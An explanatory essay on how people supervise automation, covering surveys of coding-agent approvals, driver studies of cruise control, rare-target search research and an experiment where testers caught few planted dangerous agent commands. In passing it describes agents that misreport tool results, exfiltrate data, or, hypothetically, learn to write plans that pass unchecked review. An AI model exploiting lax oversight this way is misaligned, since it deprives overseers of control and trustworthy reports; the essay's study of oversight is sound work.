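In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing code can't fully replace reviewing actions, because an agent can read a password file or send data to an outside server without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards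 to make up for it, and only 20% of all respondents kept logs of agents' actions or audited them.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets or personal data without checking. All of these findings are self-reported by people who had used agents for a median of 12 months, so they give no direct evidence of change over time. They do suggest that not every developer moves from approving to monitoring in the orderly way Anthropic describes.

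### Experts give the agent longer runs

People may also check in less often because they know the work well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. Each prompt triggered about five actions in typical novice sessions and about 12 in expert sessions, where it also produced roughly five times as much text.

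Much of that gap reflects what experts work on. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. That compounds to about 40% more from the bottom of the scale to the top, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

Experts also got better results from these longer runs. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, 15% of expert sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novice sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so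 a person can evidently leave most of the execution to the agent and still control the goal.

This kind of experience differs from the number of sessions completed. An accountant can count as an expert on his first day with the tool if he knows exactly which rules a script must enforce, while a senior engineer with hundreds of sessions counts as a beginner when she first asks about an unfamiliar programming language. The study therefore can't show how months of use affect users' checking.

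The study can't show that experts check more carefully, either. Claude rated expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected its mistakes, so careful checking already counted toward a higher rating. The study also measures success only up to the end of the transcript, so a script that passes its tests but miscalculates tax three months later would count as a success. It does give a reason not to treat every long, uninterrupted run as neglect.

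### Browsing and office agents

All of these figures come from coding agents or from tools used mainly for coding. None of the studies follows people over time as they supervise an agent that books travel or files expenses. Anthropic found that software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on its public programming interface, while no other field made up more than a few percent.

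In a pilot programme described by Anthropic, researchers at Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied a snapshot from spring 2026 of how people divide a wider range of work with Claude. In more than half of the conversations, people handed over a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction, and people usually adapted the output before using it. These findings cover conversations in general, not only those with agents, and don't show what the same people do after six months.

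Experience may affect checking differently outside software. Anthropic points out that developers can run code to see whether it works, which makes it easier both to trust an agent and to catch its mistakes. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much knowledge as producing it. Anthropic expects this to slow the growth of trust, but people may also stop checking sooner if they find it too much work.

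### When is checking less a mistake?

A decline in checking is complacency only if people end up checking too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, argued in 2000 that investigators can call operators complacent only by comparing how often they check with the optimal rate. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who looks at a gauge exactly as often as the risk justifies will miss some failures that begin and end between two looks. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki object that the word serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the real fault may be poor design.

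Comparing people's behavior with an optimum can change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight where one of several tasks is automated, and applies the result to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient.

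By the earlier rule, users should check an agent's action roughly when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c*, that is, when the chance of harm times the chance of catching it times the loss is greater than the time the check takes. Suppose one action in 2,000 is harmful, a check catches half of these, and each check takes 10 seconds. If a harmful action destroys four hours of work, or 14,400 seconds, the expected benefit of a check is 14,400 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000 = 3.6 seconds, so the user would be right to let the agent run. If the loss is 40 hours, the benefit is 36 seconds and the user should check every time. The break-even point is a loss of about 11 hours. So if two developers both switch on auto-approve after 200 sessions, one may be sensible and the other reckless, depending on what their agents can access.

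The result depends just as much on the quality of the check. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. At that rate, the benefit of checking against a 40-hour loss drops from 36 seconds to 9.8 seconds, slightly less than the time the check takes. People who only glance at a prompt before clicking may therefore lose little by stopping, but that doesn't make the agent safe to leave alone. They may need a better check or an agent with less access.

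Users can also check only some of an agent's actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls on its public interface, or one in 125, were irreversible. If all the serious harm in the example came from such actions, about one in 16 of them would be harmful, and checking one would save seven and a half minutes on average, even with the four-hour loss. A user who read only those actions would check less than 1% of what the agent does and still cover all of the serious risk, provided that something reliably identified them. Reviewing the code later also reduces the value of approving steps, but only for harm that the user can still undo by then, which excludes data that has left the company's network.

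By this standard, some of the habits that Wu and colleagues report look questionable. Developers approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review more commonly than any other type of action, with 36% doing so often or very often. Much of this access is probably harmless reading of documentation, but data can also leak this way. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where *L* is presumably large, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

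### Why users may get the sum wrong

The user has to infer *p* from what she has seen, and a short run without trouble is poor evidence. In the June study from Anthropic, a typical session had about four turns, with around 10 actions per turn. After 50 such sessions, a user has seen some 2,000 actions. If one in 2,000 is harmful, there is a 37% chance that she has seen no harmful ones, and she could reasonably conclude that the agent is safer than it is. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015 in which a team of track workers relied on even less evidence. They walked back along a line that was open to trains because they had done the same earlier that day without incident.

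The burden of a check is also easy to misjudge, since ten seconds of reading may break a much longer stretch of concentration on something else. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automation for their attention. Developers who run an agent in one window and write code in another are in that position. Checking is a greater burden for them, so their *c* is higher and some of the decline in checking is justified, although the agent is no less dangerous.

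Ignorance of the risks does not seem to be the main problem. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference persisted after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, distinguishes people who fail to see a risk from people who see it and accept it. Many of these developers appear to see the risk and accept it. That may even be rational for them personally, because checking takes up a developer's own working time, while her employer and its customers bear most of the loss from a leaked customer database.

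## Does long use teach people where a system fails?

Someone who checks only part of a system's work has to know which part is likely to go wrong. Many drivers prefer to learn this by using the car. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022), Carney, Gaspar and colleagues tested how well that works by following people for six months after they bought a car with adaptive cruise control. This Level 1 feature doesn't steer, so its limits should be easier to learn than those of partial automation.

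### Six months with a new car

Carney and colleagues recruited 39 drivers who had bought their cars within the previous six weeks and had never owned one with the feature before. The team tested the drivers' mental models, meaning their understanding of what the system does, when it works and when it fails. The 37 who finished took the same test at the start, after 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, and at six months. The test had 20 true-or-false statements, such as whether the system reacts to a traffic cone or a ball in the road (it doesn't), and three scenarios in which drivers had to describe what the car would do. Eight of the 23 questions covered the system's functions and 15 covered its limits. Drivers also rated their confidence in their true-or-false answers.

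The drivers understood the functions from the beginning, answering 89.5% of questions about them correctly in the first test and 87.8% in the last. Their score on the limits rose from 57.5% to 65.9%, or about 1.25 more correct answers out of 15. The overall score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, just short of a statistically significant gain (p = 0.08). Confidence rose from 70.6% of the maximum to 84.1%, a clearly significant increase. A fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which co-sponsored the study, states that understanding improved but omits how uncertain the improvement was.

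The drivers learned about the system's limits mostly in the first month. Their test scores reached 64.5% by week 4 and rose only 1.4 points over the next five months, while their confidence rose by another 4.7. Even the early gain may not all come from driving. No comparison group took the tests without using the system, so some drivers may have just got better at the test or looked up the answers. Some may also have lost marks for answers that were correct for their own cars, because the test described a typical system.

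### Confident and mistaken

Carney and colleagues used a clustering method to sort the drivers into four groups by their final scores and confidence. The starting values in the table are the final values minus the changes they report.

| Group at six months | Drivers | Test score, start to end | Confidence, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and confident | 10 | 75.3% to 90.5% | 74.4% to 93.6% |
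| Strong but unconfident | 8 | 62.5% to 87.5% | 72.2% to 75.0% |
| Weak but confident | 12 | 70.6% to 67.0% | 71.3% to 89.8% |
| Weak and unconfident | 7 | 62.8% to 51.6% | 62.2% to 71.1% |

The largest group, 12 people or about a third of the drivers, ended up confident with a weak understanding of the system. At the start they looked much like the ten drivers who ended up confident with a strong understanding. Both groups became far more confident, but only the ten learned more about the system. Assuming the 12 scored about average on questions about the system's functions, they answered about 56% of the questions about its limits correctly. Most of those questions were true-or-false, and a driver who guessed would get about half of that type right.

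The table shows that some people were both confident and poorly informed after six months of ownership. Carney and colleagues note that Lenneman and others also found such a group in an earlier six-month study, which they called "misinformed". The table can't show that experience made these drivers worse, because the researchers formed the groups from the final scores. People who had a lucky last test were more likely to land in a strong group and appear to have improved, while people who had an unlucky one were more likely to land in a weak group and appear to have got worse.

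### Does knowing the limits help in an emergency?

After the six months, 27 of the owners drove a simulator for about 40 minutes with adaptive cruise control on. COVID-19 restrictions kept nine others away. In one event, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle. The researchers had programmed the system to ignore the motorcycle, so the car sped up towards it. In the two other events analysed, the system failed to respond to roadworks and to a vehicle drifting towards the shoulder. Owners with higher test scores didn't brake or steer significantly earlier in any of these three events.

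The team then compared the owners with two groups from its previous experiment, who had faced the same events. Screening and training had produced one group with a strong understanding of the system and another with a weak one. The owners' test scores fell between those of the two groups. The strong group reacted to the motorcycle sooner than the owners. The owners did about as well as the strong group with the drifting vehicle, and their reactions at the roadworks did not clearly differ from either group's.

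Carney and colleagues conclude that six months of use taught drivers less than a short but extensive introduction. The test scores fit that conclusion, but because of the screening, the strong group's advantage may not be due to training alone. The owners also drove the simulator only once, at the end, so we don't know whether their reactions had improved. Across all three groups combined, drivers with higher scores tended to react earlier in every event. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, also found that users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, while their trust in it had no effect.

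### Warnings that nothing confirms

Drivers who know a system's limits may forget them. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems examined this in a simulator experiment published in 2013 and also described in Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*. They divided 51 people into three groups and gave each group a different description of the same adaptive cruise control. The first description was correct, the second left out the system's problems, and the third added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks.

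Whatever the drivers had read, their understanding moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Those who had read about the extra problems began to forget them, and this also affected their behaviour. Beggiato and Krems tracked behaviour with a visual side task that drivers could do as often as they liked. Drivers do less of this task when they expect trouble. By the second drive, the drivers who had read the extra warnings were already less alert to the situations described in them.

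In that experiment, forgetting was the right response, because the extra problems didn't exist. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues) followed fifteen drivers who read the owner's manual and then drove a test car on the road, along one route, ten times in two months. Their learning levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. More worryingly, they too tended to forget limits they never met, and these limits were real. A driver who has never seen a warning come true can't tell whether it is false or describes something rare.

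The dissertation's abstract doesn't quantify the fading, and drivers who repeat one route are unlikely to meet anything new. The owners in Carney and colleagues' study, who drove wherever they liked, did not on average lose knowledge of limits. But the researchers asked them about those limits again every few weeks, which may have helped them remember. Beggiato and colleagues recommend such reminders. Telling drivers about limits also did no lasting harm to trust, which rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers but fell without recovering among those who had to discover the problems themselves.

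### What a few rare events can teach

If drivers forget failures they never encounter, encountering more of them should help. *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 16 people new to adaptive cruise control. Each person drove a simulator four times, about a week apart, and every drive contained five situations. Three were common situations that the system couldn't handle properly, such as fog or a group of cyclists. For half of the drivers, the other two were harmless, such as passing a row of billboards. For the other half, they were rare problems, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes or a cement truck whose shape the system might not recognise.

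After each drive, every driver rated 54 statements about the system. Scores could range from −30 to 15, and confident mistakes lost extra points. Drivers who encountered rare problems averaged 8.1, and the others averaged 5.8. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that drivers who didn't encounter rare problems needed four sessions to reach the level the other group had shown after one, and suggests that rare events could speed up learning.

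There are good reasons to doubt that rarity made the difference. The drivers who met rare problems also met more problems, 20 over the four drives compared with 12, and Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. No one took the test before the first drive, and with eight people in each group, one group could easily have known more to begin with. If rare events taught drivers more each time, the gap between the groups should have widened over the four sessions, but both groups improved at a similar rate.

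Better knowledge also didn't lead drivers to take over more often. Drivers who had met rare problems switched the system off in 15.6% of the common problem situations, compared with 25.8% for the others. They switched it off in 20.3% of the rare ones. Leaving it on may often have been safe, so these figures don't measure mistakes. Pradhan and colleagues wonder whether the common problems had come to seem minor by comparison, which would be a drawback of experiencing serious failures.

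### How little 300 clean runs prove

Most people encounter failures irregularly, and a long run without one is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system fails on each use with probability *p*, and one use doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, so *np* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*.

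A commuter who makes ten trips a week completes 300 in 30 weeks. If the car handled every trip without failing, her upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The car may be far more reliable than that, but her own experience can't rule out one failure in every 100 trips, or about one every ten weeks. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks per working day reaches 300 in six weeks. The bound is the same, but a 1% failure rate would mean a failure every two weeks. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 uses without a failure, which is 60 years for the commuter at 500 trips a year and 12 years for the agent's user at 2,500 tasks a year.

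Even the 1% bound holds only if future uses resemble past ones. If just ten of the commuter's 300 trips were in heavy rain, her record on those trips can't rule out a failure rate of 26% in such weather. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few trips.) Likewise, if only 20 of the agent user's 300 tasks involved changing a database, the bound for database work alone is about 14%.

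The user must also have noticed any failures that occurred. If she would notice only half of them, 300 tasks that seemed fine are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%, and if she would notice one in five, up to about 5%. This matters more with agents because their finished work can contain silent defects, which are errors that trigger no alarm and pass the checks in place.

One person's experience therefore can't replace shared records. A thousand commuters with 300 clean trips each would have 300,000 in total, which lowers the bound to one in 100,000. A carmaker or an AI company that collects reports from all its customers can learn about failures that no single customer could infer from her own use. But a customer benefits only if someone tells her about those failures, and the driving studies suggest that she may then forget them.

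### Learning a list of limits, or an open-ended task

Experience helps more when one failure teaches people to expect others. Pradhan and colleagues could list their simulator situations in a table. These included roundabouts, sharp curves, worn lane markings, fog, a motorcyclist cutting in and a car without tail lights. The list isn't complete, but a driver who has had trouble in fog once knows to take over next time, and she can usually see the fog before she reaches it.

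An agent's user has no such table. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance. Success may depend on how the user words a request, what else the agent has read, and what the files contain. Suppose an office agent files 40 expense claims correctly for a traveller, then records a client dinner as a personal meal because the note on the receipt is ambiguous. The traveller might conclude that the agent is bad at handling restaurant receipts, handwriting or ambiguous notes, and each conclusion would lead him to check different claims next month.

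The kinds of mistake that agents make are easier to list than the situations in which they make them. Mitchell and colleagues mention agents that invent tools, use real tools with the wrong settings or misreport what a tool returned. But users can't tell from such a list when to expect a mistake. A driver who knows that a system fails in fog knows when to take over, whereas an agent could use the wrong settings at any step of any task.

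The contrast is weaker for agents with narrow jobs. Someone who uses an agent only to file receipts can learn how it behaves, much as a driver learns how a car behaves, provided the agent stays the same. Users can also experiment with agents more safely. A developer can give an agent a difficult task on a spare copy of a project and see what breaks, while a driver who tests the limits of her cruise control on a motorway puts people at risk. Pradhan and colleagues call exposing drivers to such situations safely an unsolved problem.

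Some evidence suggests that people use poor cues to judge whether an AI system is right. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also cite a 2026 study by Shipi Dhanorkar, Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, in which experienced developers using coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Bad work can also be fluent, follow a sensible plan and pass its tests, so a user who relies on these cues may see many failures without getting better at predicting them.

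That evidence concerns how people judge plans and finished work. Predicting failures before a task starts is a different skill, and the driving researchers' method would be the most direct way to measure it. Users could estimate the agent's chance of success before each task, in their first week and again after six months. If they learn from long use where the agent fails, their later estimates should match the results more closely. If they have become like the weak but confident drivers, their later estimates will be more extreme but no more accurate.

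### Does supervising an agent wear down the supervisor's skill?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents lose the abilities they need to do it. This is a stronger claim than that users fail to learn. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to step in when it fails.

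This is a loss of skill at the work itself, whereas the fading that Beggiato found was a loss of knowledge about the machine. A reminder could be enough for a driver who has forgotten that her car may not detect motorcycles, but a developer who can no longer follow complicated code would need practice to recover the skill. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do their tasks without AI. They add that beginners may never acquire the skill if an agent does the work from the start.

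Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers often train or evaluate agents using people's reactions, including whether a person approves an action. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If training counts that approval as success, later versions of the agent may produce plans that are even easier to approve without careful checking. They present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

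The part of the argument that says supervising an agent takes knowledge of the work is well supported. When coding sessions in Anthropic's study ran into trouble, experts rescued far more of them than novices did. The studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite only partly support the claim that using agents reduces this knowledge.

The closest evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of the risk that doctors lose skill at colonoscopy after exposure to AI. It concerns professionals in a demanding job, but it is observational, so something other than AI might explain a decline. The doctors were also still performing the examination themselves rather than supervising an agent that acts on its own. Another study, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues reasonably call this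 "initial evidence", since essay writers are not supervisors and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone catches.

The work by Dhanorkar and colleagues concerns people overseeing agents, and describes shortcuts and developers who feel "cognitively distant" from the code they must review. But busy people take shortcuts even when they are still able to do better. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post, about how tedious the job feels. None of this evidence, as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, measures the same people's ability to supervise agents before and after months of doing so.

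They anticipate the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. That is a good reason to think that supervising agents is harder than searching the web, but it doesn't show that people get worse at supervising them.

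An experiment could separate lost skill from reduced effort. Researchers would test developers before they start using an agent and again six months later, each time giving them code with hidden faults, plenty of time, and clear instructions to find every fault. A comparison group would keep writing code by hand. If the agent's users found fewer faults than before and the comparison group didn't, they would have lost skill. If they still found the faults in the test but missed similar ones in their daily work, their skill would be intact, and practice without AI would do little to help.

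## Why do supervisors miss rare failures?

A supervisor who has kept her skills and is making an effort can still miss a failure, especially the first in a long while. She may not be looking when the system fails. She may look straight at the failure without noticing it, because she doesn't expect one. Or she may see what is happening and do nothing, because she trusts the system to handle it.

Suppose a coding agent asks permission to delete a folder that holds the only copy of some data. One developer clicks "approve" while reading her email. Another reads the command, but after sixty harmless ones he doesn't register the folder's name. A third notices which folder it is but assumes the agent has made a backup. The log shows the same approval for all three, but telling them to look at the request would help only the first.

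### One failure in half an hour

*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested how well people notice automation that fails only once. The flight simulation had three tasks: tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. One group did all three at the same time, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a much simpler visual monitoring task.

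In the group with three tasks, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the 30-minute session than when it came in the last ten. People who only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods. The three-task group was also worse at noticing the automation's single failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control.

People with other work to do probably stopped looking, over time, at the part that seemed to run itself. This is an inference from the difference between the groups, since Molloy and Parasuraman counted detections. An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh supports the inference. When people had other tasks, after about 20 minutes they detected far fewer failures if the automation's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently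 in both conditions.

The group with the simple task also did worse at the end of the session than at the beginning, even though they had nothing else to do. Competing work is evidently not the only problem. Monitoring may also become harder to sustain when it is dull, and people's minds may have wandered even if their eyes stayed on the screen. A driver on an empty motorway is in much the same position. A developer who works on something else while the agent runs is more like the people with three tasks.

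These declines took less than half an hour, whereas the filmed drivers changed over weeks. A driver who has become less attentive over a year of ownership may become even less attentive during each long trip, and a study that averages over whole trips would not separate the two effects.

### Searching for things that are seldom there

People also miss things when searching is their only job and they have as much time as they like. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people search much less accurately when targets are rare. In the experiment, as described in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016), volunteers without special training looked for tools in images with some of the clutter and ambiguity of X-rays. They did 2,000 searches in which 2% of the images contained a tool, and a few hundred in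 which half did. When tools were rare, the volunteers missed a significantly larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of images with a target was lowered from 50% to 1%. According to Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, people can miss 30–40% of targets that appear in only 1–2% of searches.

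Kunar and colleagues list three explanations from earlier research. Searchers may stop looking too soon, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or press the "nothing there" button out of habit. Only the second explanation clearly involves looking without expecting to find anything.

That demand can be rational. Suppose a searcher wants to make as few mistakes as possible and a share *p* of the images contain a target. She should report a target only if what she sees is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to appear in an image with a target as in one without. At *p* = 50% this threshold is 1, so she should report a target whenever what she sees is more likely to appear in an image with one. At 2% the threshold is 49, and at one in 1,000 it is 999. She should therefore dismiss many faint signs that she would have reported when targets were common.

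A miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. If 2% of cases are failures and a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio that justifies intervening falls from 49 to 1, so a supervisor should step in whenever the evidence is more likely under a failure than under normal operation. But if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who approves every command is right 99.9% of the time. Her experience gives her little reason to change, even if the one wrong approval could destroy a database.

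Researchers disagree about how serious the effect is. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that misses are easy to reduce. In their account, people speed up when targets are rare, and some of their misses are slips they can fix if allowed to change their last answer. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, call the effect stubborn and cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate it. For the user of an agent, a chance to correct a slip helps only if the command has not run yet or its effects can be undone.

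Professionals miss rare targets too. In a study that Wolfe describes, radiologists read 100 breast scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers also mixed the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal workload over many months, so that cancers remained rare. In that setting, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double their miss rate when half the scans showed cancer. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found the same problem in newly trained luggage screeners (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013). Becker and colleagues also cite two studies in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when they were rare.

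Experiments by Becker and colleagues show that expectations affect how often people miss rare targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the searches contained a T. When the researchers added 50 searches with feedback, many or all of them containing a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making Ts seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at items that resembled the added targets, but did not examine more of the display.

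This benefit was narrow. When people searched for both Ts and Os, the improvement for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the added searches. Expecting one kind of target may not help people much in finding another. In an extreme case Wolfe describes, researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a stack of lung scans, and only four of 24 radiologists reported it. They were looking for small, round, white nodules, and the gorilla was big, irregular and black. Similarly, a user who has learned to watch for clumsy code from an agent may miss a command that sends a password to an outside server.

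### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

A driver can see an obstacle and still hit it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars (2018), reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

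Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. They crashed despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. With so few drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%, but even 19% is high for people who were looking at the road.

Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver has to understand the need to act, and that watching the threat or holding the wheel is not enough. The drivers had just spent half an hour in a car that handled everything. When an obstacle appeared, many may have expected the car to handle that too.

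Some of the crashes may have had causes other than trust in the automation. The 28% includes collisions with bags as well as cars, and a driver might see a bag, judge it harmless and drive over it, as some people would in an ordinary car. Drivers on a test track might also assume that the researchers would not let them get hurt.

Timing is also a problem, even for careful supervisors. When an obstacle first comes into view, a car that is about to brake behaves the same way as one that isn't. A person driving by hand knows that nobody else will brake, but a supervisor who waits to see what the car does uses up time she may need for braking.

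*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, found such a delay. When a hazard developed, drivers using partial automation began to respond significantly later than those driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted in advance. The study found one significant difference in when drivers first looked at a pedestrian, but its discussion suggests this could be due to chance. Drivers using automation therefore don't seem to have responded late because they looked late.

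### One dangerous command in a coding session

The closest test on agents is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

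Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is between roughly 12% and 16%. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline looks like the one in the flight simulator, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late or how it chose when to show it. If the timing depended on how far a tester had got, the late group would contain more people who clicked through prompts quickly, and they might have missed the command early on as well. If Anthropic assigned the timing at random, the decline would be much better evidence that long sessions make people less careful.

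The vendor recorded testers' decisions, but not where they looked or why they made those decisions. Some may not have read the prompt, some may have read it without noticing anything odd, and some may have thought the agent knew what it was doing. Others may not have understood the command. That lack of knowledge could help explain why so few testers stopped the command early in the session, but it would not grow over the next 50 prompts.

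Radiology researchers use eye tracking to separate some of these explanations. Wolfe describes how they sort missed tumours into those the radiologist never looked at, those the radiologist looked at for less than about half a second, and those the radiologist studied but did not report. In older research, the three kinds were about equally common. Anthropic could record how long testers looked at the dangerous part of the command. It could then ask those who studied that part but still approved the command whether they had misunderstood it or trusted the agent.

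The testers did much worse than the volunteers in the search experiments, who typically found more than half of the rare targets. Unlike the volunteers, who knew what they were looking for and had no other task, the testers were busy coding and hadn't been told to look for dangerous commands. That made them more like the radiologists who missed the gorilla. The testers' experiment also didn't include a condition with frequent dangerous commands, so we can't tell how many of the misses were due to rarity.

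Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Users have more reason to read a plan because they are more likely to find something they want to change. But most rejections of plans probably reflect disagreement about the work, so the 39% doesn't show that users would notice a danger hidden in a plan.

The experiment's conditions could have biased the result in either direction. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own work at risk, and some may reasonably have thought a destructive command could do no harm there. A developer on her own project might read more carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them often try harder, and a developer at the end of a long day doesn't have that incentive.

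Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which it reported had blocked 89% of the same commands. The count of 143 could still be accurate, but the company chose the commands, the setting and the comparison. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger among routine prompts, but weaker evidence that developers in general would catch only one in seven.

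### Does a more reliable system let more failures through?

If people miss more failures when failures are rare, improving a system could in principle make things worse. The number of missed failures per action is

missed failures = *f* × (1 − *q*),

where *f* is the share of actions that fail and *q* is the catch rate. An improvement lowers *f*, but it may also lower *q*, because the supervisor sees fewer failures and pays less attention. The result depends on which falls faster.

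Suppose an agent fails in 100 of every 10,000 actions, and a new version fails in 10. In each row below, the supervisor's catch rate falls to 5% with the new version. The starting rates are invented, except for 17%, which is the early rate in Anthropic's experiment.

| Catch rate before | Missed failures before, per 10,000 actions | Missed failures after, per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 83 | 9.5 |
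| 50% | 50 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 5 | 9.5 |

Suppose a system becomes ten times more reliable, and its supervisor now misses almost every failure that remains. She misses about a fifth as many failures as before if she used to catch half of them, but nearly twice as many if she used to catch 95%.

This reversal can happen only if the supervisor was very good to begin with. If failures become ten times rarer, more can get through than before only if she used to catch more than 90% of them, even if she now catches none. If failures become half as common, the threshold is 50%. In general, when failures become *k* times rarer, misses can increase only if the old catch rate was above 1 − 1/*k*.

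Drivers may well start above that threshold for obvious failures, such as drifting out of a lane on a clear day. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were far below it. If developers on real projects are similar, they will let through fewer dangerous commands per action as agents become more reliable, however inattentive the developers become. The worry that better automation makes people less safe therefore applies more to cars than to permission prompts.

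Figures from a baggage-scanning game suggest that making targets rarer could increase the total number missed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If those catch rates held at exactly 1% and 0.15%, players would miss 8 targets per 10,000 searches at the higher frequency and about 11 at the lower. These frequencies are the most favourable to such an increase, because the very rare targets actually appeared less than 0.15% of the time, which would mean fewer misses. The game also compared different objects, some of which may have been harder to see.

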